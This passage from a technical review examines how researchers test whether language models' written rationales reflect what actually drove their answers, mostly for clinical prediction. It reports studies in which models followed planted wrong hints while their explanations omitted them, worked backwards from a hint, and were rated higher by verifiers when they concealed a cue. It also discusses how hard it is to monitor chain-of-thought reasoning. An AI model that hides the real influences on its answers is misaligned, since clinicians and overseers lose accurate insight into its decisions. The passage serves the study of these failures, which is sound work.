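Removing one finding at a time has another weakness that better settings cannot fix. The invented 52-year-old woman has a rising glucose level and had diabetes in a past pregnancy, and the rationale for her prediction cites both findings. The table shows what three imaginary models predict as a researcher deletes these findings from her record.

| Record | Model A: either finding is enough | Model B: needs both | Model C: uses neither |
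|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | High | High | High |
| Without glucose | High | Low | High |
| Without pregnancy history | High | Low | High |
| Without both | Low | Low | High |

Model A uses both findings, so its rationale is faithful. But deleting either finding leaves the prediction unchanged, because the other still produces "high". Model C, whose rationale is false, gives the same results on single deletions, so only the last row distinguishes the two models.

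Barez and colleagues require that negating a step should change the answer, and this requirement has the same difficulty. Applied strictly, it would make both of model A's reasons irrelevant. Examination questions make this error likely because they usually contain several clues to one diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one element at a time misses such interactions and so gives only a lower bound on causal influence.

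Deleting findings in every combination solves the problem, but the number of versions of the record to test doubles with each finding. Two findings give four versions, five give 32, and 20 give more than a million. A quicker check is to delete everything the rationale cites at once. Model A's prediction would then become "low", which supports the rationale as a whole but doesn't show whether each reason in it affected the prediction. Another quick check is to keep a single finding and delete the rest, which would show that model A can predict "high" from the glucose alone.

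Counting only changed answers can also miss a real effect. If deleting the glucose lowers the probability of "high" from 95% to 70%, most single runs will still return "high". A researcher has to sample each version many times to see the shift.

### Comparing the influence of a concept with its mentions

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured such shifts. In their method, a second language model lists the *concepts* in a question, such as the patient's vital signs, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. Let x be the original question, x′ an altered version and y a possible answer. The causal effect of a concept is

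CE = Σᵧ P(y | x′) · log [P(y | x′) / P(y | x)]

averaged over the altered versions. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the answers are distributed as before. If a change lowers the probability of one of two answers from 90% to 60%, CE is 0.31. If the probability falls only to 80%, CE is 0.04.

The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of the model's explanations that cite the concept as an influence on its answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts. It approaches 1 when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that influence the answer and omit the others.

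Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 MedQA questions that describe a patient. They only removed concepts in this test, because the right response to a small change in a clinical value is hard to specify. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% credible intervals are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the ranking is uncertain. The scores suggest that the models' explanations reflected what influenced their answers to some extent, but not closely.

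The method can also identify errors in an explanation. One question is about the long-term management of a 19-year-old woman's condition after she collapses at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, is alert and oriented, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals.

| Concept | Claude: CE | Claude: EE | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
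| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

Claude's explanations never mentioned the concept with the largest effect on its answers. A clinician reading them would think that the patient's vital signs and her refusal had mattered most. GPT-4o's low score on this question (0.13) is less informative because none of these three concepts moved its answers much. A correlation ignores the size of the effects, so the score can depend on differences of a few hundredths.

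The two GPT models rarely mentioned demographic details in their explanations, and these omissions were faithful because the details had little effect on the models' answers to these questions. The result may not carry over to risk prediction, where Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the demographic line changed the reasoner's predictions.

The definition assumes that a researcher can change one concept without affecting the others, but medical findings are often too closely linked for that. If a chart lists insulin, the diagnosis is easy to infer even after the word "diabetes" is removed, so the measured effect of diabetes will be too small. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. They suggest changing several concepts at once, which is also the remedy for model A.

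### Editing the model's own reasoning

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning text itself, which none of the experiments above did. They tested two models that answer questions about medical images, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on 1,000 clinician-written questions about radiology scans. Their main results are based on the roughly 500 questions with a fixed answer, mostly yes or no.

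Bhowal and colleagues had each model write its reasoning and an answer. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the side of the body or whether a mass was present, and recorded the answer that the edited text implied. The researchers kept the edits that implied a new answer, replaced the original reasoning with the edited version, and counted how often the first model's answer changed to the implied one. This is stricter than counting any change, since a model that answered at random would also change its answers often.

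Medical image models tend to follow whatever text they are given, even when it contradicts the image. An answer that follows the edited reasoning might therefore reflect this tendency rather than how the model normally uses its own reasoning. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers presented the same edited text in two ways. They either put it in a new prompt, labeled "Evidence" and accompanied by an instruction to trust it, or put it where the model's own reasoning would be and had the model write only the answer that came next.

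| Share of answers that moved to the implied value (%) | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text as outside evidence | 33.3 | 55.9 |
| Edited text as the model's own words | 73.5 | 61.6 |

LLaVA-Med's reasoning seems to have little effect on its answers under the first method but to determine most of them under the second. Bhowal and colleagues regard the second as the stronger test, because nothing indicates to the model that someone else wrote the text, and treat the first as a lower bound on the reasoning's influence. Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing any clinical fact altered only 1.7% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 2.8% of MedGemma's, so wording alone explains little of the effect.

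The researchers measured deference separately. The instruction to trust the evidence accounted for 9 percentage points of MedGemma's changed answers and none of LLaVA-Med's. They then dropped the instruction and varied only the supposed source of the text. LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer 34.3% of the time under the neutral label and 16.0% when the label was "your own earlier finding". Whether the note was attributed to a senior radiologist or a medical student made no difference to LLaVA-Med's answers and a slight difference to MedGemma's.

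These results are better evidence than the redaction experiment that the model depends on its written reasoning, but they leave some doubt about ordinary runs. Normally the image and the reasoning agree, and either might be enough to produce the answer, as with model A. The edits show that the text can override the image when the two conflict, but not that the model needs the text when they agree. Some edits also nearly give the answer, for example when they change the diagnosis itself.

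An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the edited text without saying so. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in a later step without comment. A model given a rationale edited to say "left lung" could likewise use the image to answer for the right lung without mentioning the discrepancy. Bhowal and colleagues found that both models they tested followed the edited text more often when a blank grey picture replaced the scan, which fits this explanation. Both were least likely to follow edits that swapped left and right.

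REVEAL outputs its prediction before its explanation, so a developer would have to reverse the order in the prompt to run this test, and would then be testing a different system.

### Planting a hint

If ethnicity leads a reasoner to write about obesity, and the sentence about obesity then leads it to answer "yes", editing that sentence could change the answer. The rationale would then pass the editing test even though it omits the influence of the ethnicity field. Hint tests look for such omissions by adding an influence that the researcher can include or leave out.

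Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each of their 100 questions, naming one option as correct. When the hint was right, the models chose the hinted option 99% to 100% of the time. The table shows the results for wrong hints.

| Model | Accuracy without hint (%) | Accuracy with wrong hint (%) | Chose the hinted option (%) | Explanation mentioned the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91 | 26 | 74 | 0 |
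| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89 | 20 | 80 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 13 | 85 | 0 |

Claude chose the wrong option in about 80% of cases whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. A clinician who reads that an answer rests on a hint can still discard that answer, but ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations did not include this information.

A subtler cue, the position of the right answer, had no such effect. Afolabi and colleagues repeated Turpin and colleagues' test by showing the models three example questions whose right answer was always B. When the right answer to the next question was not B, the models picked B only 1% or 2% of the time, and no explanation mentioned position. Gemini was less accurate when B was right (80%) than when B was wrong (97%), the opposite of the expected bias. The researchers suggest that newer models may be more robust, or that the questions were too easy for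 position to matter.

The physicians and laypeople in the study also rated the same models' answers to 30 forum questions without hints. On a five-point scale, physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. For completeness, the scores were 4.19, 3.24 and 2.98. Physicians also judged ChatGPT's answers the least likely to cause harm. The physicians' ratings of logical consistency ranged only from 4.02 to 4.10, so a reader could not have told from them that one model was far more open about hints than the other two.

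Laypeople found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand (4.20) and ChatGPT's the hardest (3.83). They gave ChatGPT and Claude almost the same score for trustworthiness. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to follow when physicians considered those answers more accurate and complete. Agreement among the raters was only moderate in both groups.

A line that names the right option is an artificial influence, but hospital records contain something similar. A mistaken diagnosis can pass from one progress note to the next until it reads like established history. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of misleading line on 8,627 questions. One was a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong option, and the other only asserted that the wrong option was correct.

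| Model | Chose the false option: fabricated claim (%) | Bare assertion (%) | Response did not mention the line: fabricated claim (%) | Bare assertion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63 | 73 | 10 | 73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43 | 62 | 54 | 93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 49 | 52 | 87 |

The figures for mentions come from a subset of 1,153 questions. The bare assertion misled every model more often, and every model mentioned it less often in its responses. GPT-5.4 chose the false option 71 percentage points more often when the assertion was attributed to an authority, but 4 points more often when the same assertion was attributed to a patient.

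Many current models write a long reasoning trace before a shorter response to the user. In the two models whose traces Linzmayer and Elhadad could read, 81% to 98% of traces mentioned the misleading line. Clinicians usually see only the response, because the companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full trace. Afolabi and colleagues scored only what the user sees, so the hidden reasoning of ChatGPT and Gemini may still have mentioned the hint, even though both models scored zero.

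### Does silence about a hint prove unfaithfulness?

Barez and colleagues treat a model's failure to mention a hint as evidence that its written reasoning is a rationalisation. They cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint, a planted answer, about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Their most telling example is a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer is 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 because 4/5 is 0.8.

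In 2026, Zaman and Srivastava objected that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness, because reasoning that leaves out a hint may still be faithful. Other researchers treat the mention of a hint as a separate property, *monitorability*, which is how well an overseer can detect an influence from the text. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

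Much of the disagreement comes from expecting a rationale to be both accurate and complete. Suppose a hint leads a model to write arguments for option B, and those arguments then cause it to choose B. The rationale is accurate about the last stage of the process, but it is incomplete because it omits the hint that led the model to argue for B.

Linzmayer and Elhadad tested whether reasoning that doesn't mention a misleading hint can still carry the hint's influence. They took 40 traces in which the DeepSeek model had chosen the false option without mentioning the hint. They cut each trace at regular points, attached the part before the cut to a copy of the question without the hint, and had the model finish 30 times. Any pull towards the false option therefore had to come from the trace.

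The pull toward the false option grew along the trace. The probability of that option typically reached 50% at 35% of the way through with fabricated claims, and at 72% with bare assertions. The written steps therefore affected the answer, which supports Zaman and Srivastava's caution. But they passed on the line's influence without any mention of it, the omission that worries Barez and colleagues. The evidence comes from one small model, and the researchers selected cases in which the line had a clear effect. They also had no comparable traces from clean questions, so the late rise with bare assertions may partly reflect the point at which the model usually settles on an answer.

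Completeness matters more to a clinician. A clinician who reads a good argument for B will not learn that a copied error prompted it, no matter how much the argument contributed to the prediction. An explanation that omits the hint is therefore unfaithful in the sense that it leaves out a critical cause, but the omission does not show that the written reasoning had no effect.

Failing to mention a hint counts against a rationale only if the hint changed the answer. When Afolabi and colleagues gave Claude correct hints, its explanations never mentioned them, but 89% of the answers had been right without a hint. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's results, only 2% to 15% of responses that did not mention a fabricated claim had chosen the false option, compared with 61% to 88% of those that did not mention a bare assertion.

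### How the grading method changes the score

Researchers also have to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. Afolabi and colleagues used a program that searches for phrases such as "the hint suggests". To avoid counting rejected hints, it excludes explanations in which words such as "ignoring", "despite" or "although" come before "hint". *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) used a much broader list, which includes "hint", "notice", "observe" and "note that". The table applies both sets of rules to three invented sentences.

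| Sentence in an explanation | Admits an influence? | Afolabi and colleagues | Mehta |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Although the findings fit A, the hint says B, so I choose B." | Yes | Not counted | Counted |
| "I see no hint in this question." | No | Not counted | Counted |
| "Note that her blood pressure is low." | No | Not counted | Counted |

The narrow program misses a plain admission, while the broad one counts a denial and an ordinary clinical remark as acknowledgements. Researchers could report either program's score as an acknowledgement rate, but the two scores would not be comparable. Afolabi and colleagues checked samples by hand and found perfect agreement, though they note that their program may miss subtle mentions.

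The instructions to the model matter even more. Mehta planted wrong hints in general-knowledge questions for 11 models. With an ordinary request to think step by step, 20.7% of responses counted as mentioning the hint. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised this only to 21.8%. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised it to 100%, but 68.2% of responses to questions without hints then also counted as mentioning one. Some of these may have been denials like the second sentence in the table. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models follow wrong hints more often.

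In a follow-up, Mehta asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. In 99.4% of the ordinary trials, the model answered that it had noticed one. Mehta takes this as a sign that models see hints and choose not to report them. But the question was leading, and a model's later account of its own processing needs testing as much as its first explanation does.

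Linzmayer and Elhadad had a language model judge whether each text mentioned the misleading line, and a human annotator agreed almost perfectly with its judgments on 100 cases. Their standard was lenient in one respect, because repeating a fabricated claim counted as disclosure even if the response presented it as an ordinary fact about the patient. A reader of such a response would not learn that the claim had come from outside the case or how much it had affected the prediction.

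In a test closer to an overseer's task, a second language model then read either the trace or the response and estimated whether something outside the clinical evidence had steered the answer. With guidance on what to look for and a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean answers, it caught 78% of the steered answers when reading gpt-oss-120b's traces. When reading only the responses, it caught at most 32% for any model. The researchers developed the guidance on the same data, so these figures are probably optimistic.

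### Reasoning that the model does not write down

A model's written text can only show its reasoning if the model does the reasoning there. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes models better at solving problems without written steps. Factors include some changes to a model's architecture and lower *perplexity* after initial training, which means the model predicts text more accurately. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve a different ability, controlling what the written reasoning contains.

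OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for how well an overseer can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and urges all the leading companies to publish this relationship for their own models.

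Neither source tested clinical rationales, but their findings suggest that a stronger reasoner could reach its answer before writing its rationale in more cases. Editing the rationales would then change fewer answers, even if the rationales read better. A developer who replaces the reasoner in a clinical system would have to repeat the faithfulness tests, because the old model's results may not hold for the new one.

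## What verifier scores and agreement between samples track

Testing one rationale properly can take hundreds of model runs, too many to repeat for every rationale a clinical system samples. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses faithfulness measures only during training. Working systems select among samples by a verifier's score or by agreement between the samples, which require much less computation. If either signal rose with faithfulness, selecting by it would also give clinicians more faithful explanations.

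### How selection magnifies a weak relationship

Suppose a researcher could measure the faithfulness of every path in a pool and found that it had a correlation of ρ with the verifier's score. If both quantities follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship, the expected faithfulness of the path that best-of-N picks is

E[f] = μ + ρ · σ · m_N

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of faithfulness in the pool, and m_N is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of N random draws exceeds the mean, about 1.5 for 10 draws and 2.5 for 100.

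If ρ is 0, the selected rationale is no more faithful on average than one picked at random, however many paths the system samples. If ρ is not 0, sampling more paths makes the effect of selection larger. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 rationales raises average faithfulness by 0.75 standard deviations if ρ is 0.3, and lowers it by the same amount if ρ is −0.3.

Real scores seldom follow bell curves at the extremes, and rare errors can do more damage than the formula implies. For example, a verifier might rank most paths sensibly but give its top score to any path with a fluently invented test result. If one path in 200 contained such an invention, best-of-N would pick one for 5% of patients with 10 samples, 39% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. The rate rises with the same verifier because a larger pool is more likely to contain such a path.

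This is Cobbe and colleagues' explanation for the fall in accuracy they saw after 400 samples. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which best-of-N selection beat a majority vote on school mathematics but lost to it on a group of harder benchmarks, where the verifiers were less reliable. A majority vote offers some protection against an odd reasoning path because that path gets only one vote.

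### The missing experiment

A direct test would sample a pool of paths for each patient, then compare the causal faithfulness of the path the verifier picks with that of a random path from the same pool that reaches the same answer. If the answers differed, the comparison would mix faithfulness with accuracy. No published study appears to have run this test, in medicine or elsewhere. The test would suit any system that chooses among rationales, including EviGen, which ranks ten.

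Pools of samples can contain both better and worse rationales. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) drew 128 samples for each question with a planted hint and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. They estimated the chance that at least one of k such samples mentioned the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance approached 90% at 16 samples for a small Gemma model but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was a line of metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra samples hardly raised it.

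A path that mentions a hint is of little use if the system shows a different one. If each of the ten paths in a pool has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 65% of pools contain at least one mention, but a path chosen at random mentions it only 10% of the time. The real figure may be higher or lower, depending on how the system selects the path it shows.

The closest study to a direct test suggests that it could be lower. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions on general subjects and collected cases in which the cue changed a model's answer. They sampled each case ten more times, looking for two responses with the same answer, one that admitted the cue's influence and one that did not. GPT-4o, acting as a reward model, rated each response separately from 0 to 10.

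Excluding ties, the response that concealed the cue got the higher rating in 63% of pairs from a Gemini model and 71% of pairs from a Qwen model. The figures for individual cue types are all higher, from 65% to 100%, so the size of the preference is uncertain. The margins of error are also wide, reaching 39 points for one figure. But the response that concealed the cue got the higher rating more often for every model and cue that had pairs.

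Chua and Evans suggest that a rater who doesn't know that the cue changed the answer may mistake an honest admission for a hallucination. Raters may also prefer confident text to the wavering that often comes with an admission. Length could contribute too, since the response that concealed the cue's influence was the shorter one in 69% to 82% of pairs. A rule that scores only the final answer would rate both responses equally, as the derivation for outcome labels also implies.

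GPT-4o was not a trained verifier, and it was prompted to judge how well each response followed the user's instructions. The questions were not clinical, and admitting a cue is only one part of faithfulness. Still, a medical verifier could plausibly have the same bias for a stronger reason. "The professor chose B, so I will too" is poor medical reasoning, so a verifier trained to reward good medical reasoning should mark it down even when it is the model's actual reason for choosing B.

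*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls this preference "faithfulness bias" and argues that a reward model given only the generated text cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from rationalisation. However, the survey overstates its evidence by describing Chua and Evans' result as a finding about models fine-tuned with reward models. Chua and Evans had no access to those reward models and used GPT-4o as a substitute.

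A perfect outcome filter would keep only correct reasoning paths. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) compares the faithfulness of those paths with that of all paths, using a measure based on altering operations in the reasoning. Keeping only correct paths raised the score by 1.6 to 7.4 percentage points for all four models that made mistakes, though two of these gains could easily be due to chance. The largest gain, from 50.7% to 58.1%, implies a score of about 43% for that model's incorrect paths.

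Part of the gain comes from keeping easier problems. Correct paths contain fewer operations to alter, and models follow alterations more often when a path has few operations. Adjusting for the number of operations removed 23% to 34% of the largest gap, and other differences between problems may explain more of it. A clinical system has to choose among several paths for one patient that all give the same answer, and a filter for correctness cannot help with that choice.

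Training can also change the causal role of reasoning without changing accuracy. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), an extra reward for causally important reasoning improved measures of reasoning quality but left final accuracy about the same. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the improvement.

Explanations can be selected directly for faithfulness. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes FaithMATE, which samples several reasoning texts for each question, scores each with a faithfulness measure, and uses the most and least faithful texts to train the model. The researchers keep other faithfulness measures for evaluation only, which helps show whether the model has merely learned to satisfy the measure used in training. None of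 the clinical verifiers in the earlier sections learned from faithfulness labels.

### What moves a verifier's score

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, measured how far verifier scores moved when they deleted the question, changed its numbers, swapped it for another question, or cut some of the solution's steps. They tested four openly available verifiers for mathematics, three step-level and one outcome-supervised.

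Deleting every step and leaving only the final answer changed the scores most, especially on two of the harder datasets. Changing the numbers in the question also had a large effect, particularly on school mathematics, while deleting the question had the smallest effect.

The researchers then had the verifiers choose solutions based on the damaged input. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four mathematics benchmarks for two of the verifiers, each paired with a different reasoner.

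| What the verifier read | Step-level verifier (Skywork 1.5B), best of 16 | Outcome-supervised verifier (Llama 8B), best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Another question and full solution | 65.4 | 24.0 |
| *No verifier, one solution* | *64.4* | *24.8* |

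Xu and colleagues describe the effect of removing the question as minor. That fits the Skywork verifier, which kept 1.7 points of its 2.1-point gain. The Llama verifier lost 3 points of its 10.4-point gain, which is harder to call minor.

When the Llama verifier was given the wrong question, using it was slightly worse than using no verifier. Accuracy fell from 25.4% with four solutions to 24.0% with eight, a small example of how choosing from more solutions can amplify a verifier's mistakes.

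The researchers conclude that verifiers mainly judge whether a text is coherent and complete and fits the question, without really understanding the problem. Part of this has a milder explanation. Solutions to mathematics problems usually repeat the quantities in the question, so a verifier can often reconstruct a missing question from the solution. Deleting the question then removes little information, as some of Afolabi and colleagues' redactions did.

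A clinical rationale quotes only a few findings from a long record. If it says that a patient's BMI is 34, a verifier without the chart cannot check that figure, so deleting the chart should reduce a verifier's accuracy more than deleting the question does in mathematics. A verifier that makes little use of the chart would be dangerous because it would give high scores to coherent rationales based on invented findings. Scoring REVEAL's paths with another patient's notes would be an easy way to test whether its verifier uses the chart.

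"Causality" in the title refers to whether a solution follows from the problem. Xu and colleagues never altered the reasoner's input, so their results cannot show whether the verifiers preferred faithful text. The results do show that these verifiers respond strongly to complete, orderly arguments, which a model can write whether or not they describe what produced the answer.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

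Some verifiers, such as Med-TIV's, write a critique before their verdict, which lets researchers compare the two. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, did this with judges, which are language models that read two responses to a request, list reasons and name the better response. They took examples from a dataset in which human experts explained their preferences, and split each explanation into separate points. Another model then matched each of the judge's reasons to at most one point. The measure, *rationale consistency*, is the average share of the experts' points that the judge recovered.

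One request was for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, preferred the same response as the expert. o3 made three of the expert's four points, including that the other response broke the length limit. o3-mini made none of them, and instead praised the winning response for its emojis and for a heading that claimed to respect the limit.

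The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts during training lowered its rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward also depended on the reasons, consistency rose to 0.37, and the larger of two judges averaged 84.6% across two benchmarks, compared with 80.3% under the verdict-only reward. When the reward depended only on the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

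Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, estimate that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts come with flawed critiques. The share for individual judges ranged from 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 44% for a judge with seven billion parameters, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 34%. A language model classified the critiques by comparing their main arguments with those of human annotators, and its classifications matched hand labels in 45 of 49 cases. Without the human arguments, the same model matched the hand labels in only 36.

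On mathematics problems, the researchers found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare. Their explanation is that a judge choosing between two responses will be right half the time by guessing, while a guess at a mathematical result almost always fails. By this argument, a yes-or-no risk prediction and a verifier's choice between "correct" and "incorrect" are both more like the judges' task than like mathematics. Med-TIV's verdict-based training has the same weakness. However, nobody has measured how often medical verifiers reach correct verdicts through invalid reasoning, and the judges in both studies compared general-purpose responses.

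Both studies use human reasons as the standard, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that comparison with human reasons cannot establish faithfulness. o3-mini may have chosen the winning advertisement because of its emojis, in which case its critique was faithful but its judgement was poor. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls such cases "deceptive alignment", but nothing in the experiment shows that the judge was hiding its real reasons.

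A correct verdict is weak evidence that a verifier responded to the right features of a reasoning path. If a verifier favours paths with stylistic features like emojis and confident headings, it can be accurate on average and still select a superficial rationale to show the clinician.

### Does a majority vote change faithfulness?

Plain voting avoids verifier errors but relies on agreement among the samples. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta had four models answer 100 school mathematics problems with 1, 5 and 20 sampled reasoning paths. For each path, Mehta also asked the model for the final number without any reasoning. A path scored 1 if its answer differed from this direct answer, on the grounds that the reasoning must have changed the answer, and 0 if the two matched.

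| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 paths (%) | Average faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 paths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78, 90, 86 | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78, 74.3, 74.3 | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98, 99, 98 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81, 86, 83 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect of voting depends on the model, and that Claude reasons more faithfully but "overthinks" when it writes several paths. The study's design cannot support this. The model writes each path separately, with the same prompt and settings, so the number of paths does not affect what it writes in any one of them. The faithfulness score is an average over all the paths, not only those that win the vote, so its expected value is the same for 1, 5 and 20 paths.

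Claude's jump from 0.27 to 0.89 must come from something else, perhaps failed requests or errors in extracting the answers. Claude's reported accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible on 100 problems. Another table in the paper implies 74%, since Claude originally got 78 problems right, then gained 14 and lost 18.

The changes for the other models are small enough to be noise. With one path for each of 100 problems, the margin of error should be about ±10 points, but the paper reports ±4.

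The test gives the same score to all paths that reach the same answer to a problem, whatever their reasoning, so it cannot help anyone choose between two rationales for one answer. In one of Mehta's voting examples, five paths answer 72, 72, 62, 72 and 72, and the correct answer is 72. If the model also answers 72 when asked for the number alone, the four correct paths score 0 and the path with the arithmetic slip scores 1.

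### Removing the concepts that a model cites

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, looked at agreement in medicine. They gave 150 MedQA questions to six models, including MedGemma and OpenBioLLM, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on biomedical texts. Each model wrote its reasoning and an answer, and listed the main clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then removed one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS) is

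CFS = number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / number of cited concepts

In one case the paper works through, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium and has a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini predicted low parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts.

| Concept removed | New answer |
|---|---|
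| Congenital dysmorphic features | Same |
| Cardiac anomalies | Different |
| Maternal substance use | Same |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Different |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Different |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 3/5 = 0.60. But two of the five concepts, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are the model's inferences and do not appear in the case as printed. The researchers may have edited the answer option about parathyroid hormone, which would have made that option harder to choose. Otherwise they had nothing to remove, and the answer changed without an edit. Counting only the three concepts in the case gives 1/3, or 0.33.

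Over the whole study, Bolla and colleagues report that only 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The average faithfulness score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. They also asked each unchanged question ten times and measured *answer consistency*, the share of runs that gave the same answer. Its correlation with the faithfulness score was −0.466, so questions that a model answered more consistently tended to have lower scores.

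The researchers take this as a warning about self-consistency. They argue that a model may always give the same answer because it has learned a shortcut, and then write a plausible explanation to justify that answer.

They make a similar argument about agreement between models. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8% on average (shared concepts divided by all distinct concepts on either list). MiniMax and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers, with an overlap of 9.3%.

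The overlap between models is hard to interpret because repeated runs of a single model overlapped about as little, from 3% to 14% with an average of about 7%. Yet the reasoning texts from those runs were similar in meaning, with average similarity scores between 0.66 and 0.89. The models may have used different names for the same concept, such as "fever" and "raised temperature". If so, the low overlap between models is weak evidence that their reasons differed.

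The paper also contains some inconsistencies. The scores in its two main tables average 25%, not 23.3%. One table gives DeepSeek's reasoning a similarity of 0.66 and another gives 0.59. The paper lists MiniMax as the model with the most consistent answers, at 0.93, but the main table gives MiniMax 0.91 and MedGemma 0.96. These differences are too small to change the overall conclusions.

### Faithful, or just easy to flip?

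A simpler explanation for most of these results is that the faithfulness score measures how easily an answer changes. OpenBioLLM's answer consistency was 0.73, so 27% of its plain reruns departed from its usual answer, which is close to its faithfulness score of 0.28.

The comparison can be made more exact. Let pᵢ be the probability that a model gives answer i to a question, and let p be the largest of these. Two runs on the identical question differ with probability

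1 − Σᵢ pᵢ² ≥ 1 − p

The inequality holds because no pᵢ is larger than p. So, on average, at least 27% of OpenBioLLM's answers would change between two runs even if the researchers removed nothing.

Bolla and colleagues did not include reruns with nothing removed as a control for the removal test. They set the temperature at 0.7 for the ten repeated runs but do not report one for the runs with a concept removed. If those runs also used 0.7, random variation could account for OpenBioLLM's entire score. A temperature of 0 would eliminate most of the random variation, but an answer only slightly more likely than the next one could still change after any small edit to the wording.

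In another experiment in the paper, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each question three times, with instructions to keep every clinical detail. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed under each condition.

| Model | Plain rerun (at least) | Paraphrase | Cited concept removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 16 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 17 | 30 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 8 | 14 | 33 |
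| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9 | 14 | 13 |
| MedGemma 27B | 4 | 10 | 23 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 27 | 51 | 28 |
| *Average* | *12* | *22* | *25* |

On average, rewording a question changed almost as many answers as removing a concept the model had called important. For OpenBioLLM, rewording changed nearly twice as many answers as removal. Rewording is an imperfect control because a paraphrase alters more words than a removal, and some paraphrases may have lost a detail.

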